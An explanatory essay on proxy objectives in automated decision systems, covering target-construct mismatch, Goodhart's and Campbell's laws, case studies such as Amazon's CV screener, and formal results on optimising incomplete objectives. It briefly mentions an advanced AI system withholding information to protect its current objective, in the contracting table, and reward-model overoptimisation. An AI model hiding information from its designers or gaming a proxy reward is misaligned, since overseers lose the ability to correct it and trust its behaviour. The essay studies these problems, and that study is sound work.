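# Proxy objectives in automated decisions: why systems optimise stand-in targets and who pays for the errors

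## What is a proxy objective?

A proxy objective is a measurable stand-in for what people want a decision to achieve. Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use automated decision systems to sort applicants, patients and claims. These systems need a target that a computer can count, but much of what people want from the decisions cannot be counted. For example, a court deciding whether to hold a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person would commit a crime if released, but it only has records of arrests. The builders of a system therefore choose something in the records that usually goes along with what they want, and the system optimises for that. This often works tolerably well, but when the proxy differs from the real goal, a system can meet its target and still make decisions that none of its builders would defend.

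The terms used to describe proxy objectives come partly from statistics and partly from machine learning. One invented example of a firm hiring salespeople is enough to explain most of them.

### The firm and its model

Suppose a firm that sells office equipment receives 2,000 applications for sales jobs each year and has time to interview 200 people. It wants to hire good salespeople. This is its *intended goal*, the purpose of the decision, whether or not anyone has written it down. Nobody at this firm has, and the managers would disagree about what makes a good salesperson. One would say closing deals, and another would say having customers who still buy ten years later.

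To choose between applicants, the firm needs to know how well each would do the job. Nobody can observe this when the application arrives, because the work has not happened yet, or fully observe it afterwards, because no instrument measures job performance directly. A quality that a decision depends on but that no one can observe directly is called a *construct*.

The firm does have a ledger of what each past recruit sold in the first year. It pairs those figures with the recruits' old application forms and trains a model on them, which means fitting a statistical formula that predicts first-year sales from the contents of a form. First-year sales are the *target variable*, or label, which is the recorded quantity the model learns to predict. The model then scores the 2,000 new applicants, and the firm interviews the 200 with the highest scores.

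Choosing a proxy objective is a judgement, though it may not feel like one. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that an employer who wants "good" candidates must first define that word as a specific, measurable property. They said that reasonable people will disagree about which property to use, and that each choice can affect the groups protected by discrimination law differently.

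High first-year sales are this system's proxy objective. The term is broader than "target variable", because a system can pursue a stand-in without predicting anything. The firm could instead have written a rule by hand, such as requiring two years' experience and a driving licence, or trained a model to imitate its managers' past choices. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use college admissions to distinguish these approaches, and reserve the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. All of these approaches use something measurable, such as experience, a manager's past approval or a sales total, as a stand-in for being a good salesperson.

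### How an accurate model picks the wrong person

Suppose the model predicts first-year sales perfectly for two of the applicants, Ruth and Daniel. Ruth would record £600,000, of which £400,000 would come from customers she found herself and £200,000 from customers her colleagues had spent months courting and whom she signed up in their absence. Daniel would record £500,000, all from customers he found himself. The model therefore ranks Ruth above Daniel.

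The firm would have made the £200,000 in sales anyway. Ruth's total includes it only because her colleagues' totals fall by the same amount, so she adds £400,000 to the firm's sales, while Daniel would have added £500,000. If there is only one job, hiring Ruth instead of Daniel leaves the firm's sales £100,000 lower for the year, even though the prediction was correct.

Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write *Y\** for the unobserved quantity that people care about and *Y* for the recorded one that the model predicts. If new business is all that matters to the firm, then here

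*Y* = *Y\** + *T*,

where *T* is the business a salesperson takes from colleagues. If everybody took the same amount, *T* would raise every score equally and leave the ranking as it was. The harm comes from *T* differing between people. A model trained on *Y* will also favour anything on the application form that goes with a large *T*, since from the ledger alone it has no way to tell the two parts of the sum apart.

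The gap between the target variable and the construct is the *target-construct mismatch*. When the gap systematically favours one kind of person over another, researchers call it *label bias*. Ruth's lunchtime customers are an example of label bias, but a clerk's random typing errors in the ledger are not, because they roughly cancel out with enough records.

Wang and colleagues also use the example of hiring on predicted sales. They point out that this target omits politeness to customers and getting along with coworkers, and that a person who sells well but fails at these can lower the company's overall sales. *Compensation and Peer Effects in Competing Sales Teams*, a study of department-store sales data, found that the way a store pays its staff changes their incentives to help colleagues or compete with them. Its results suggest that wide differences in ability help firms that pay by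 team and hurt firms that pay by individual. A salesperson's effect on the firm therefore extends beyond her own sales, although these results do not measure how many customers are poached.

Sales records are also a misleading basis for promotion. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2018) found that firms promoted workers on their current sales at the expense of other observable characteristics that better predict how someone will do as a manager. The paper leaves open whether this was a mistake. The hope of promotion may motivate salespeople enough to outweigh the harm done by some bad managers, in which case the firms knowingly used a poor proxy for managerial ability because it encouraged sales.

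The same structure appears wherever organisations sort people. Guerdan and colleagues list re-arrest standing in for re-offending, loan default for creditworthiness, supervisors' reviews for job performance and the cost of care for medical need. None of these pairs is absurd. Wang and colleagues concede that some mismatch is always present, and social scientists have long worked with imperfect proxies. They distinguish the two uses because social scientists mostly study aggregates, whereas a decision system applies the proxy to one person at a time. The size of the mismatch and whom it favours therefore matter more than the fact that a system uses a proxy.

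A vendor who reports that a model is 90% accurate nearly always means that it is 90% accurate at predicting the target variable. Guerdan and colleagues found that researchers studying how people and models decide together similarly tend to score both against the recorded label and call it "ground truth", though the people in the study may have been thinking about something broader.

### Who decides, and what a mistake costs

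The firm in the example is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions. If it bought the model from a software company, that company is the *vendor*. A firm that builds its own model is both. Ruth and Daniel are *decision subjects*, the people the decisions are about, and they had no say in choosing the target.

A system that sorts people can refuse someone who qualifies (a *wrongful denial*) or approve someone who does not (a *wrongful grant*). Whether someone qualifies depends on the intended goal. If good salespeople are those who bring the firm the most new business, then turning Daniel away was a wrongful denial and letting Ruth through in his place was a wrongful grant. An error count based on the target variable, first-year sales, would miss both because the firm made no mistake by that measure.

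The *error cost* is the loss that a wrong decision causes, whoever suffers it. In this case the firm loses £100,000 of sales, Ruth's colleagues lose commission, and Daniel loses a job he would have done well.

The losses from rejecting Daniel are harder to see than those from interviewing Ruth. An interviewer might notice something about Ruth, and if not, her colleagues will soon complain. Daniel never gets an interview, so the firm has no sales record for him, and next year's model trains on data that doesn't include him. Statisticians call this problem *selective labels*, meaning that the data include outcomes only for people whom an earlier decision let through. A hiring firm can therefore find people it wrongly accepted in its records, but few of those it wrongly rejected.

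### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

So far, nobody in the story has reacted to the model. Ruth would have taken those customers even if the firm hadn't used one. But people do react once jobs or money depend on a number, and two adages from the 1970s describe what tends to follow.

The better-known one began in central banking. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they targeted the quantity of money instead. Economists measure that quantity in several ways. According to Goodhart's encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), each country tended to choose the measure whose relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation, had been most stable until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would explain some of that, but Charles Goodhart,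 then an adviser at the Bank of England, was struck that the breakdowns looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed a law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He later wrote that he had intended it as "a humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Britain's experience with the monetary system it adopted in 1971 had given him some reason for pessimism. *Problems of Monetary Management*, the paper containing the line, describes that experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

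The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her article about the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following the scholar Keith Hoskin.

Strathern's version makes a different claim. Goodhart warned policymakers against relying on a relationship between two quantities to control one of them. A measure of the money supply can remain accurate after its relationship with inflation has broken down. Strathern's wording is about the worth of a single measure, and it drops Goodhart's "tend to", which turns a generalisation into a rule without exceptions. Goodhart's sentence doesn't explain why the regularity collapses, but his encyclopedia entry gives two reasons. The people under control change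 their behaviour to meet the target, a point he shares with the economist Robert Lucas. The authorities, who would like to announce a success, may also adjust their own conduct or ignore manipulation they notice by others.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion independently and, according to Manheim (2020) in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, before Goodhart did. His conclusion, known as Campbell's law, is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor.

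One of Campbell's cases was a teaching experiment in Texarkana, run by outside contractors whose fees depended on how much each pupil's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. The scores stopped showing what the pupils knew, and the pupils got worse lessons. Another case was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a department solves. Burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to old unsolved burglaries. Campbell cited evidence that they had probably not committed some of these. He called his laws pessimistic, limited them to "at least" the United States, and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. He also thought that achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers were aiming at general competence.

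Goodhart has since applied his own law to machine learning. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, model a case in which the training data are clean, but people assessed later know that a formula will judge them and alter their details at some cost to themselves. In the sales firm, applicants would learn which answers score well and give those. Other writers have used the name much more broadly. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, count at least four mechanisms that go under it, and complain that loose terminology hides the differences.

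First-year sales were already a poor stand-in when the firm chose them, before any applicant had heard of the model, so neither law is needed to explain Ruth's case. Goodhart and Campbell add that a stand-in that starts out sound may not stay that way once people's prospects depend on it.

### Three faults that look alike from outside

When an automated system wrongly turns someone down, that person usually sees only the refusal. Any of three faults may have caused it, and fixing one does not fix the others.

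The firm that preferred Ruth to Daniel had a *wrong target*. More data would not have helped it, because a better model of first-year sales would have found people like Ruth more reliably.

A *poor prediction of the right target* is a different problem. Even if the firm had an accurate record of what each recruit contributed, the model might predict it badly, because application forms contain little useful information or because the firm has records only for people it hired. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that US judges use in deciding whom to detain before trial. It draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, but in some of the places that use it, the rate of violent re-offending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data. Thresholds set on the original data are therefore far too severe there, and courts detain too many people. Even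 if violent re-offending is the right target, the tool's predictions are wrong for those places, and local data would improve them.

A *software fault* occurs when the program does not do what its builders specified. Even if the target and the formula are both excellent, the firm's script might sort the scores in the wrong order and invite the bottom 200 applicants, or attach Daniel's score to someone else's name.

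Engineers find software faults by comparing what a program does with its specification, and poor predictions by comparing forecasts with recorded outcomes. Neither comparison tests the target itself, so a system can pass both and still have the wrong target. To discover this, somebody has to look at evidence from outside the target, such as the whole branch's sales or what Ruth's colleagues say.

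The three faults can occur together, and other things can also go wrong. Barocas and Selbst describe discrimination that arises because a model is "too good". Evolv, a company that built tools to predict which employees would quit, found that distance from home to work was one of the best predictors. The prediction was sound, and employers can reasonably care about staff turnover. But distance from work can also track race because American cities are racially segregated, so Evolv left it out.

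The wrong target is the hardest of the three to blame on carelessness, because the builders may have known from the start that their measure was not what they wanted. This raises the questions of why organisations pursue stand-ins at all and who bears the loss when one fails. The sales firm loses £100,000 by turning Daniel away, which gives it some reason to re-examine its target, whereas an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money and so lacks that incentive.

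## Why are tasks automated when nobody can fully specify them?

The sales firm automated its shortlist because it had far more applicants than it could interview, although its managers had not agreed on what makes a good salesperson. Many organisations that automate decisions about people are in the same position. They want to clear a backlog, save staff time or treat identical cases alike, even if they cannot say what a right decision is. For decades this held them back, because programmers needed instructions for how to make the decision.

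### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist, for example, can keep her balance without being able to state the rule she follows. The labour economist David Autor has used this idea of *tacit knowledge* to explain which work computers took over. A conventional program carries out explicit steps, so computers took over tasks whose steps people could write down, such as calculation and record-keeping. Tasks that nobody could describe this way stayed with people. Autor calls this limit on automation Polanyi's paradox.

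Autor (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, uses the task of identifying chairs to illustrate the difficulty. A narrow definition of a chair leaves out stools and rocking chairs, while a broad one includes tables and countertops. Defining a chair as something suitable for sitting on leaves the problem of defining "suitable". With machine learning, a program can learn which image features go with the tag "chair" from enough pictures that people have tagged, without anyone writing a rule. It is also hard to extract a rule from the trained model, which Autor calls "Polanyi's revenge".

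Learning from examples still requires somebody to supply the right answers. This is easy for photographs of chairs, because almost anyone can label them and most people will agree. Nobody can label an application form "good salesperson" with the same confidence. Machine learning therefore moved the difficulty from writing the rule to choosing the label. A poor label is easier to overlook than a missing rule, because the program still runs with a poor label.

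### Goals with several parts, and goals that people dispute

Some goals are hard to specify because they have many parts. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use college admissions as an example. Admissions officers want students who will do well academically, but they also consider leadership, athletic ability, unusual experience and financial need. A college that ranked applicants by predicted grades alone would favour people who take easy classes. It could combine the parts into one weighted score, but according to the chapter, such scores quickly become unwieldy and rarely get much debate. Someone would have to decide, for example, how many grade points a difficult childhood is worth. A committee doesn't have to set that number, and its members can agree to admit someone for different reasons.

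Other goals are easy to state, and people object to them. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) discusses "financial-aid leveraging", in which US universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. A $20,000 scholarship could pay one poor student's full tuition for a year. If the university instead splits it into four $5,000 awards for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere, each pays the remaining $15,000 a year, which brings in $240,000 over four years. More data would not settle whether a university should do this, and a more accurate model would only make it better at doing so.

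Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish three ways of automating a decision: coding a written rule, imitating past human decisions and predicting a recorded outcome. Each replaces the intended goal with a different stand-in.

### Coding a written rule

An agency with a written policy can have programmers turn it into software. The software's stand-in target is then the policy's criteria as the programmers understand them. Where the policy is vague, the programmers have to decide what it means, although they have no authority to make policy. The agency gains consistency, because the software applies the criteria in the same way to everyone.

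Rules can fail in cases that their drafters did not foresee. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention a system for deciding which ill people should get a state-funded carer. It had a field for foot problems, and an assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* describes a similar failure that Human Rights Watch found in a Jordanian poverty programme. A family with a car is less likely to get aid than an otherwise identical family without one, and a car less than five years old rules the family out. Owning a car is a fair sign of having money, but some poor families need one to reach work or carry water and firewood.

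### Imitating past decisions

Where people have been deciding by informal judgement, there is no explicit policy to code. Engineers once tried to write down experts' reasoning as rules. These "expert systems" failed partly because of the problem Polanyi described, that experts cannot always explain how they reach their conclusions. Engineers now more often collect examples that people have already judged and train a model to reproduce those judgements, so the stand-in target includes any mistakes people made.

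A model can match people's decisions without using the same criteria. Graders tend to give higher marks to essays with a sophisticated vocabulary, since good writers tend to have one. Software that rewards long words may therefore match the graders' marks fairly often without checking whether an essay makes sense.

The best-known failure of this kind is Amazon's tool for screening CVs. Dastin (2018) describes it in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. Work began in 2014, and a team in Edinburgh built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. They trained the models to recognise some 50,000 terms in CVs that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool rated candidates from one to five stars. One source said that everyone wanted an engine that would take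 100 CVs and pick the five people to hire.

By 2015 Amazon had realised that its ratings of candidates for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs. Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but could not rule out that the models would sort people unfairly in some other way. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

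The software may have copied biased recruiters, but Dastin does not say what label the engineers used. The models may have learned to prefer people who resembled past recruits, or only people who resembled past applicants. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, almost at random, so a version that treated men and women alike might still have been useless. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. It is unknown whether any woman lost a job because of the tool.

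### Facts and verdicts

What a system learns by imitation also depends on the exact question people answered when they made the examples. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested a shortcut for making them. Suppose an office bans short skirts and wants software to spot violations in photographs. It could ask people whether each outfit breaks the dress code, or it could save work by counting every photograph already tagged "short skirt" as a violation. Logically, the two methods should give the same answers.

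The researchers invented four codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar in a meal. For each code they collected 2,000 photographs or text snippets, and 20 people labelled every item under each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing any rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person ticked at least one feature. In the verdict condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then chose the features that justified their answer.

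People were harsher when they thought they were only describing. In this factual condition, the share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation was higher by less than 8 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals. Telling the factual labellers about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone.

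The models trained on factual labels were harsher too. When tested against people's verdicts, they were less accurate than models trained on verdicts and wrongly reported more violations. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data.

This comparison treats the verdicts as the right answers. Somebody who wants a dress code enforced to the letter could disagree, and Balagopalan and colleagues accept that how such judgements should be made is an open question. All their labellers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and their judgements affected no real dog owners. The researchers strongly suspect that developers use the short cut routinely, but say they cannot prove it because companies disclose too little about their labels. Still, the rules tested were very simple, and if a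 ban on large dogs cannot be split cleanly into a fact and a rule, it seems unlikely that a rule against negligence or misconduct can be.

### Predicting a recorded outcome

Builders can also ignore both the written policy and past judgements, and train a model to predict a later outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid. Wang and colleagues named this approach predictive optimization, and its stand-in is the recorded outcome. A committee drafting a policy debates which criteria should count and how much, but in predictive optimization the weights come from the data, so the debate is mostly about the target.

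Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan see some advantage in having to name a target for a model. They cite a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang of the rules US housing authorities use to allocate assistance. The authorities put veterans ahead of households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the programme's purpose. They may have intended this ranking, but they rarely gave reasons for it in their deliberations. Naming a target would have required them to say what they were trying to achieve. Wang and colleagues nevertheless think the method's flaws are serious enough to create a presumption against using it.

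The recorded outcome may also contain more human judgement than it appears to. An arrest record shows whom the police chose to arrest, and a performance rating shows what a supervisor thought, so a model that predicts either is partly imitating people. Even a complete record of crime would not show where a patrol would deter it, which the police need to know if they want to reduce crime. Finding that out requires experiments as well as forecasts, but forecasts are cheaper.

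### How a business aim becomes a column in a database

Builders seldom pick a target in a single decision. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* describes a project at a subsidiary of a large US internet company, where one author worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. The subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, sold car dealers leads, which are the details of people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car. The project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

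Staff disagreed about what made a good lead. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead for a dealer was someone that dealer would finance. To predict this, they needed records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared.

CarCorp had credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, so the team turned to those. The scores came as ranges because US law barred the company from getting exact figures from the credit bureaus without each person's consent, and suppliers used different ranges. According to market research and trade lore, people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get finance, so the team simplified the task to predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

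The company had used a dealer's decision as a proxy for quality, then used whether a credit score fell above or below a cutoff as a proxy for that decision. Passi and Barocas call this a "chain of proxies". Each proxy was a sensible response to the data the company had. Data, costs and the type of algorithm shaped the result far more than anyone's moral views, and the staff did not explicitly discuss the ethics of the system.

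Yet the last step changed who would benefit. A system that matched people with dealers would have given nearly everyone some chance of reaching the dealer most likely to finance them. With a cut-off at 500, people below it might never reach any dealer, even if dealers had financed such people before. But matching would also have reproduced any prejudices the dealers already had, so Passi and Barocas do not conclude that it was fairer.

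The project failed before this mattered. Many people had scores between 476 and 525, a band that straddled the cut-off, and the models did little better than a coin flip there. The team considered buying commercial credit data but could not tell whether it would help without paying for it first. They did not buy it, and the company halted the project two months later. A business analyst blamed the failure on the difficulty of telling one kind of bad credit from another. By then he was judging the project by the stand-in and no longer by the quality of the leads. This is one case, but the authors saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the company.

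### Gaps in contracts and gaps in objectives

More careful staff might have found CarCorp a better proxy, but they would still have needed one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why by comparing designing an AI system to a problem economists have studied for decades. When one person hires another, an ideal contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 leaves open what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

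A *reward function*, the AI counterpart of a contract, is a formula that assigns a value to each thing an AI system might do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts and reward functions have gaps for similar reasons.

| Why contracts leave gaps | The counterpart in designing an objective |
|---|---|
| The drafters cannot think of every circumstance. | The designers cannot either, so the system has side effects that they never thought to penalise. |
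| Thinking through and drafting more terms costs too much. | More design and engineering work costs too much. |
| Some terms would cost too much to enforce. | Engineers cannot successfully deploy some rewards. |
| Nobody can describe or verify the thing that matters. | No known technique can make a system learn it. |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more. | The designers plan to revise the objective later. |
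| The parties expect a third party, such as a court, to fill gaps. | The designers expect a third party to fill gaps. |
| One side keeps quiet or stays vague to gain an advantage. | Designers hide some information from a system to make it learn better, or an advanced system withholds information to protect its current objective. |

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that the last comparison is looser than the others, because designers do not bargain with machines. The others fit ordinary decision systems well. CarCorp, for instance, could not verify what dealers had decided. If gaps are this common, a mismatch between target and goal does not prove that anyone was careless, although Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that some objectives, like some contracts, are bad because they were badly drafted.

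A robot's reward and a person's employment contract can both leave things out, but law and custom fill the gaps in the contract. Suppose a robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room, and somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot will knock the vase over. A person paid on the same terms will walk round it, even if her contract does not mention vases, because she knows that she might have to pay for the damage or lose her job, and she would feel bad about breaking it.

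Adding a rule about vases would not give the robot a person's ability to work out what others would condemn in each case. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the vase hardly matters, unless perhaps it is sacred to the people waiting for treatment. Similarly, a caseworker free to use her judgement would realise that an amputee has a problem with his feet, but a formula that receives only the entry "no foot problems" could not.

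*Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Unlike the robot with the boxes, these models learn a good deal about human norms from their training text. They can still miss the context, for example by recommending a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol. The paper argues that developers should draw on social norms, economics and law to supply what the models miss, but leaves the technical details to later research. A conventional scoring model that receives only a few dozen fields about a loan applicant lacks even the norms that a language model learns from text.

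### What makes a stand-in attractive

When builders must use a stand-in, the cost of data strongly influences which one they choose, alongside how close it is to the goal. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say that most decision makers settle on a "target of convenience", for which data are easy to get. Balagopalan and colleagues see a powerful incentive to reuse cheap, already labelled datasets, because collecting careful verdicts for each new task would cost much more. The organisation that saves this money often does not suffer from the resulting errors.

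A recorded target also gives builders a single accuracy figure. A college can test a model on past students and report how well it predicts their grades, but it has no comparable figure for how sensibly a committee weighed talent against need. The accuracy figure makes it easy to compare products or defend a purchase, even though it measures only how well the model predicts the recorded target.

Scores also look objective. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan worry that people will examine a model's decisions less critically than an official's, even if the model learned from officials' opinions. An explicit target ought to give opponents something definite to attack, but only if they know about it. Critics of automated hiring acknowledged to Dastin that job candidates may never learn that an employer used such a tool.

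## How does optimising a proxy make outcomes worse?

A model can become more accurate at predicting its recorded target while the decisions based on it get worse. The model may learn the gap between the target and the goal. Selecting the highest scorers may also favour people whose scores are too high by luck. A system that controls resources may take them away from things its objective omits, and people may change their behaviour to score well. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ones. These categories cover most of the problems described here, although none quite fits a model that faithfully learns the gap.

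### A better predictor copies the gap

At the sales firm, a recruit's first-year sales were the sum of new business and business taken from colleagues (*Y* = *Y\** + *T*). Suppose the two amounts are unrelated across applicants, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of £100,000. Suppose also that the firm can predict exactly how much new business an applicant will bring in from the application form, but can't use it to predict how much they will take from colleagues.

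A model trained on these forms explains only half of the variation in first-year sales. Even so, the 200 applicants it ranks highest out of 2,000 would each bring in about £175,000 more new business than the average applicant, which is the best the firm could do.

The firm then adds a question that happens to reveal how much business each applicant will take from colleagues. The retrained model predicts first-year sales perfectly, explaining twice as much of the variation as before. But taking colleagues' business now raises an applicant's ranking as much as finding new customers does, so the top 200 would bring in only about £124,000 more new business than average. That gain is nearly 30% smaller than it was with the previous model.

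More accurate models often help. If the original form had revealed only part of each applicant's new business, a question that revealed the rest would have improved both the predictions and the hiring. But accuracy can also rise when hiring gets worse, so a higher accuracy figure doesn't show that hiring has improved.

The closest case in Manheim and Garrabrant's paper is an "ignored additional cause", where several things affect the measure but the goal is related to only some of them. They treat the extra cause mainly as noise, but it does more harm when the model can predict it, as in this example.

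### Picking the highest scores

Errors that favour nobody in particular can also mislead a firm, because it hires the highest scorers. Suppose an applicant's score is the sum of a true value and an error, which are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance. If someone scores *p*, what true value should the firm expect that person to have?

The true value and the error have identical distributions, so neither is more likely than the other to account for a high score. Their expected values, given the score, are therefore equal and add up to *p*, so each is *p*/2. An applicant who scores 20 points above average has an expected true value 10 points above average, and one who scores 60 points above has an expected true value 30 points above. The expected overstatement is 10 points for the first applicant and 30 for the second, so it is largest for the highest scorers.

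This is regressional Goodhart, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider the most fundamental kind because no inexact measure can avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player.

If the variances differ, the expected true value for a score of *p* is *ρ*²*p*, where *ρ* is the correlation between score and true value. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies this to picking the best of *N* candidates. The winner's expected score grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln *N*), and a fixed share of it, *ρ*², is true value. Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's expected score by only about 41%, and when *ρ*² is a half, error accounts for half of that increase.

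Under these assumptions the firm should still hire the highest scorers, since they have the highest expected value. It gets less value than the scores indicate, but more than it would by choosing at random. Demski and Garrabrant think this form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to handle, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising an estimate from evidence, gives the right correction. Here the correction halves every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. It could change the ranking if some people's scores were noisier than others', because noisier scores need a larger correction. A well-fitted statistical model already makes this kind of correction when it predicts the recorded target, but this doesn't reduce the gap between the target and the goal.

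The result also depends on the normal distribution, in which enormous errors almost never happen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how common extreme discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, and "strong" when it is harmful. Suppose a few entries in the sales ledger have an extra zero. If a recruit is listed at £6 million, a typing error is much more likely than a recruit ten times as good as everyone else, so the firm learns almost nothing about recruits' ability by choosing the highest entry.

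Selection can also reach a range where the usual relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so the relationship between recorded wind speed and damage changes in the worst storms. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such a change can be sharp, which makes it harder to anticipate than ordinary noise.

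### Taking resources from what the objective omits

Unlike a hiring model, which only chooses among applicants, some systems change the things they measure. This can cause another kind of failure, which Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) illustrates it with the length of a chatbot's answers. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but rewarding length then produces longer answers that contain no more information.

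Padding an answer mostly wastes the reader's time, but optimising a proxy does more damage when raising the measure uses up something that the rest of the goal needs. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. A person wants more of each of *L* attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. Raising any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, and each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall. The robot changes the world gradually, by a route the model does not specify, until its objective is as high as these limits allow.

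They prove in Theorem 1 that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its floor. Suppose one of the missing attributes were still above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly, which would free some of the resource without reducing the objective, and then spend that resource on an attribute the objective includes. This would raise the objective, so the objective was not yet at its maximum and the state was not final.

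The theorem does not prove that the final state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it may even be optimal, since the missing attributes may matter very little.

The paper's example is a system that ranks content for users. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. To represent the limits on users' attention and screen space, the example caps the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer includes only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective.

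Suppose that the attributes start at 2, 4, 6 and 6, and that none can fall below zero. The system might then pass through these states:

| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Content diversity | Community well-being | Objective (first two) | Utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortly before the end | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
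| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early trades are good. Lowering diversity from 6 to 5 frees 11 units of the resource (36 minus 25), while raising ad revenue from 2 to 3 takes only 5. The trades get much worse as diversity falls. Giving up the last point of diversity frees a single unit, which raises ad revenue by only 0.07 points. The system makes this trade anyway because its objective gives diversity no weight.

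Somebody watching only the objective would see it rise throughout, from 6 to 14.1. If the system, after passing the best point, keeps the first two attributes equal to each other and does the same with the last two, utility has fallen back to its starting level of 18 when the objective reaches about 94% of its maximum.

### How large the loss can get

In this example, the floor at zero limits the damage, but Theorem 2 concerns when the damage has no limit. Ignoring the floors, its condition applies to the set of all states that the resource limit allows and that give the person a utility of at least some level *u*. This set must be *compact* for every *u*, which here means that it includes its own boundary and does not go on forever in any direction. Loosely, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually run out of resources or push utility below *u*.

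By the theorem, this condition holds if and only if the following is true. For any level of utility *u* and any continuous objective that omits at least one attribute and rises with each attribute it includes, optimising the objective will eventually bring utility down to *u* or lower if the floor of any one omitted attribute is low enough. A loss of any size is therefore possible, but only if something the objective omits can get bad enough.

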